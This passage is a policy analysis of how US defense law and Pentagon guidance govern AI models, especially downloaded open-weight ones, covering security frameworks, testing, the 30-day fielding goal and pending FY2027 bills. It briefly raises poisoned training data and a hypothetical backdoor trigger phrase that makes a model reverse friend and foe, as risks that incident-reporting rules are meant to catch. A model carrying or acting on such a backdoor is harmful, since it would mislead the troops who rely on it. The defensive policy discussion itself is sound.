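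Congress also ordered new security rules specific to AI. According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, section 1512 required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. Section 1513 requires a framework of security practices for risks such as insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon must then amend its acquisition regulations "or take other similar action" so that the practices apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. Congress set a deadline of June 16, 2026 for a progress report but apparently none for the contract rules.

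These rules would cover an integrator that hosts a downloaded model, but not a developer that only posts the weights online, unless it also had a Pentagon contract. Yet the developer is the one that could have kept poisoned documents out of the training data. *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group ARI, also lists measures on documenting where data came from among the act's successes. But the office could probably meet the requirements described here without establishing which base model its download came from.

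Section 1533 covers models the Pentagon uses, so it depends less on a purchase. By June 2027 a team led by the department's AI chief must develop a "standardized assessment framework" for performance, testing, security and documentation of how developers built the models. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028, meaning those that have at least 500 users a year and aren't solely for research or testing. A popular chatbot on the secret network would qualify, but CamoGPT might not, because the Army now describes it as a research and development tool.

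Basumallik and colleagues worry that the 500-user threshold will leave out some of the most powerful systems, which may have few users. They also point out that Congress set no minimum level of performance. Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions* describes a useful alternative in section 6602, which requires intelligence agencies to track the performance of the AI they buy and the AI they build.

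### Who takes on the seller's duties?

A free download comes without a contract or a warranty, and the developer doesn't have to report flaws or provide updates. If someone discovers a backdoor in the office's model, the developer can't even warn the office directly, because it doesn't know who has copies. An integrator can take on some of these duties for a fee, and the office has to perform the rest:

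| Duty | The developer sells its own model | An integrator hosts a download | The government hosts a download |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise a level of performance | The contract can require it | The contract can require it for the service | Nobody does |
| Explain the original training | The developer | The integrator, from published documents | The office, from published documents |
| Respond to complaints about answers | The developer, within 15 business days | The integrator, within 15 business days | The office corrects the model itself |
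| Report new flaws | The developer, if the contract requires it | The integrator, for flaws it hears about | The office has to follow public reports |
| Provide new versions | The developer | The integrator chooses and tests them | The office chooses and tests them |
| Accept the remaining security risk | A Pentagon official | A Pentagon official | A Pentagon official |

The 15-day limit applies only if the contract contains the new clauses, which secret systems may not need.

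The Pentagon's guidance allows for integrators that know little about the model they host. According to a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA, the available information will depend on "the contractor's role within the software supply chain". A contractor that didn't develop the model may have to disclose what it added, such as fine-tuning, filters and system prompts. This division is sensible, but it leaves no party to the contract responsible for the base model's training.

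Some of the duties are easier to meet if the agency has downloaded the model's weights. Under Vought's memo, agencies that run independent tests must use their own data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see, and vendors must give them enough access and time. An office that has the weights can test the model for as long as it likes without anyone outside seeing the questions. Vought also encourages agencies to require that vendors restore the previous version if a new one performs worse, which an office can do itself if it kept the old weights.

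The office could get open weights from a seller under contract. Nvidia and Reflection are the open-model firms among the Pentagon's eight suppliers, and the office could ask either one for signed files, notice of flaws and a fixed period of support, and still keep the weights when the contract ended. It would have to pay for those services, but doing the same work itself would also cost money.

### Thirty days to field a model

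The Pentagon's AI strategy pushes the office to move quickly. In the January 9, 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He reportedly also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. For Reflection's Beam, released on October 16, the target date would have been November 15.

In the earlier cost model, which uses invented figures, the technical work, security testing and authorization for one change of model take about 140 person-days. Finishing that in a month, which has about 21 working days, would take seven people working full time, and workflows would still need retesting. A commercial supplier may do part of this work before it releases a model, but an office that downloads an open-weight model can't start until release day. A 30-day rule could therefore favor closed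 models from large suppliers, even though the Pentagon also wants more open ones.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Basumallik and colleagues report that it gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its procurement processes to speed up the "onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues couldn't tell whether or how the department would coordinate the procurement update with the framework.

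### The dispute over testing

Critics argue that the department is fielding AI faster while cutting the staff who check it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees the Pentagon's operational testing to cut its staff by about half, saying an internal review had found some of its functions redundant and nonessential. The office concentrates on major weapons and other large programs, so the cut probably wouldn't directly affect a small chat platform, but it leaves the platform's team fewer experts to consult. Section 218 of the 2026 act also created an alternative testing route, according to Lawfare's overview.

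In October 2026, the GAO, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300 that use AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

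The survey is too small to show how common these problems are, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The staffing figures are more worrying. In 2023 the division that helps teach the principles was allowed to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The director of the GAO review pointed out that the principles, which come from a 2021 memo, aren't binding. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to define the oversight office's responsibilities more clearly and fix the understaffing.

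A more basic criticism is that military AI should meet the assurance standards that engineers already use for dangerous equipment. Khlaaf and colleagues, for example, noted that such equipment normally needs traceable parts and data. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's safety standard for military systems, engineers list each hazard and rate its severity and likelihood, and an official must then accept the remaining risk. This process is hard to apply to a language model because ordinary tests measure rare failures poorly.

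The department's reply, in effect, is Hegseth's claim that delay is the greater risk. This is a reasonable argument for a chatbot that summarizes reports, because the planner can check the answer against the source, and people waiting for an approved tool may use an unapproved one. It is much weaker for a model that recommends targets, where a mistake could kill people before anyone noticed. The strategy's 30-day goal is apparently the same for both uses, whereas Congress told the section 1533 team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use.

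Senator Warren (2026) pressed Hegseth on testing and on the contracts themselves in a letter dated July 6. She complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about its agreements with eight AI companies, apart from the fact that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. Her ten questions, which she wanted answered by July 20, included requests for:

- the full terms agreed with each company, and whether they differ
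- the reasons for choosing Reflection, which had not yet released a model
- the limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons
- the way the department checks targeting information that AI produces
- the method for choosing a model for a particular use, and the tests that compare models

Most of these questions concern the department's suppliers. If the office downloaded its model, there would be no terms to publish, and Congress could learn about the system only by asking how the office chose and tested it. The framework due in June 2027 should answer that in general terms, but only for systems with enough users.

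### What Congress may add

The defense policy act for fiscal 2027 isn't law yet. The House passed its version on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, a week after a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that in mid-November Senator Tim Kaine still expected negotiators to settle the bill at the same time as defense spending.

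The most relevant proposals would speed up approval. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* calls for a "rapid deployment framework" for AI on the Pentagon's department-wide platforms, covering installation, security and authorization. The Senate committee's bill would standardize security reviews across the services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. If that also led the services to accept each other's approvals, the Army would have less reason to block a tool the Air Force had authorized, as it did with NIPRGPT.

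Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that both chambers' bills would also give the government broader rights to the data it needs to repair equipment, by making "government purpose rights" the default. These rights generally let the government share one contractor's data with its other contractors. If the final law extended them to tuned weights and fine-tuning examples, a second firm could take over a military model from the first. The Senate bill is narrower and doesn't address how the rights would apply to subcontractors, which often supply the model.

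*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The bill therefore wouldn't cover a developer with no contract. A separate bill, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would count a compromise of the supply chain used to train or fine-tune a model as a reportable incident.

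The House bill would also set up a program to report, track and fix incidents and vulnerabilities in any AI system that the Pentagon develops, tests, buys or operates, including models it downloads for free. If the office found a trigger phrase that made its model reverse friend and foe, other units running the same model file could learn of it through the program. The developer would still have no duty to fix the model.
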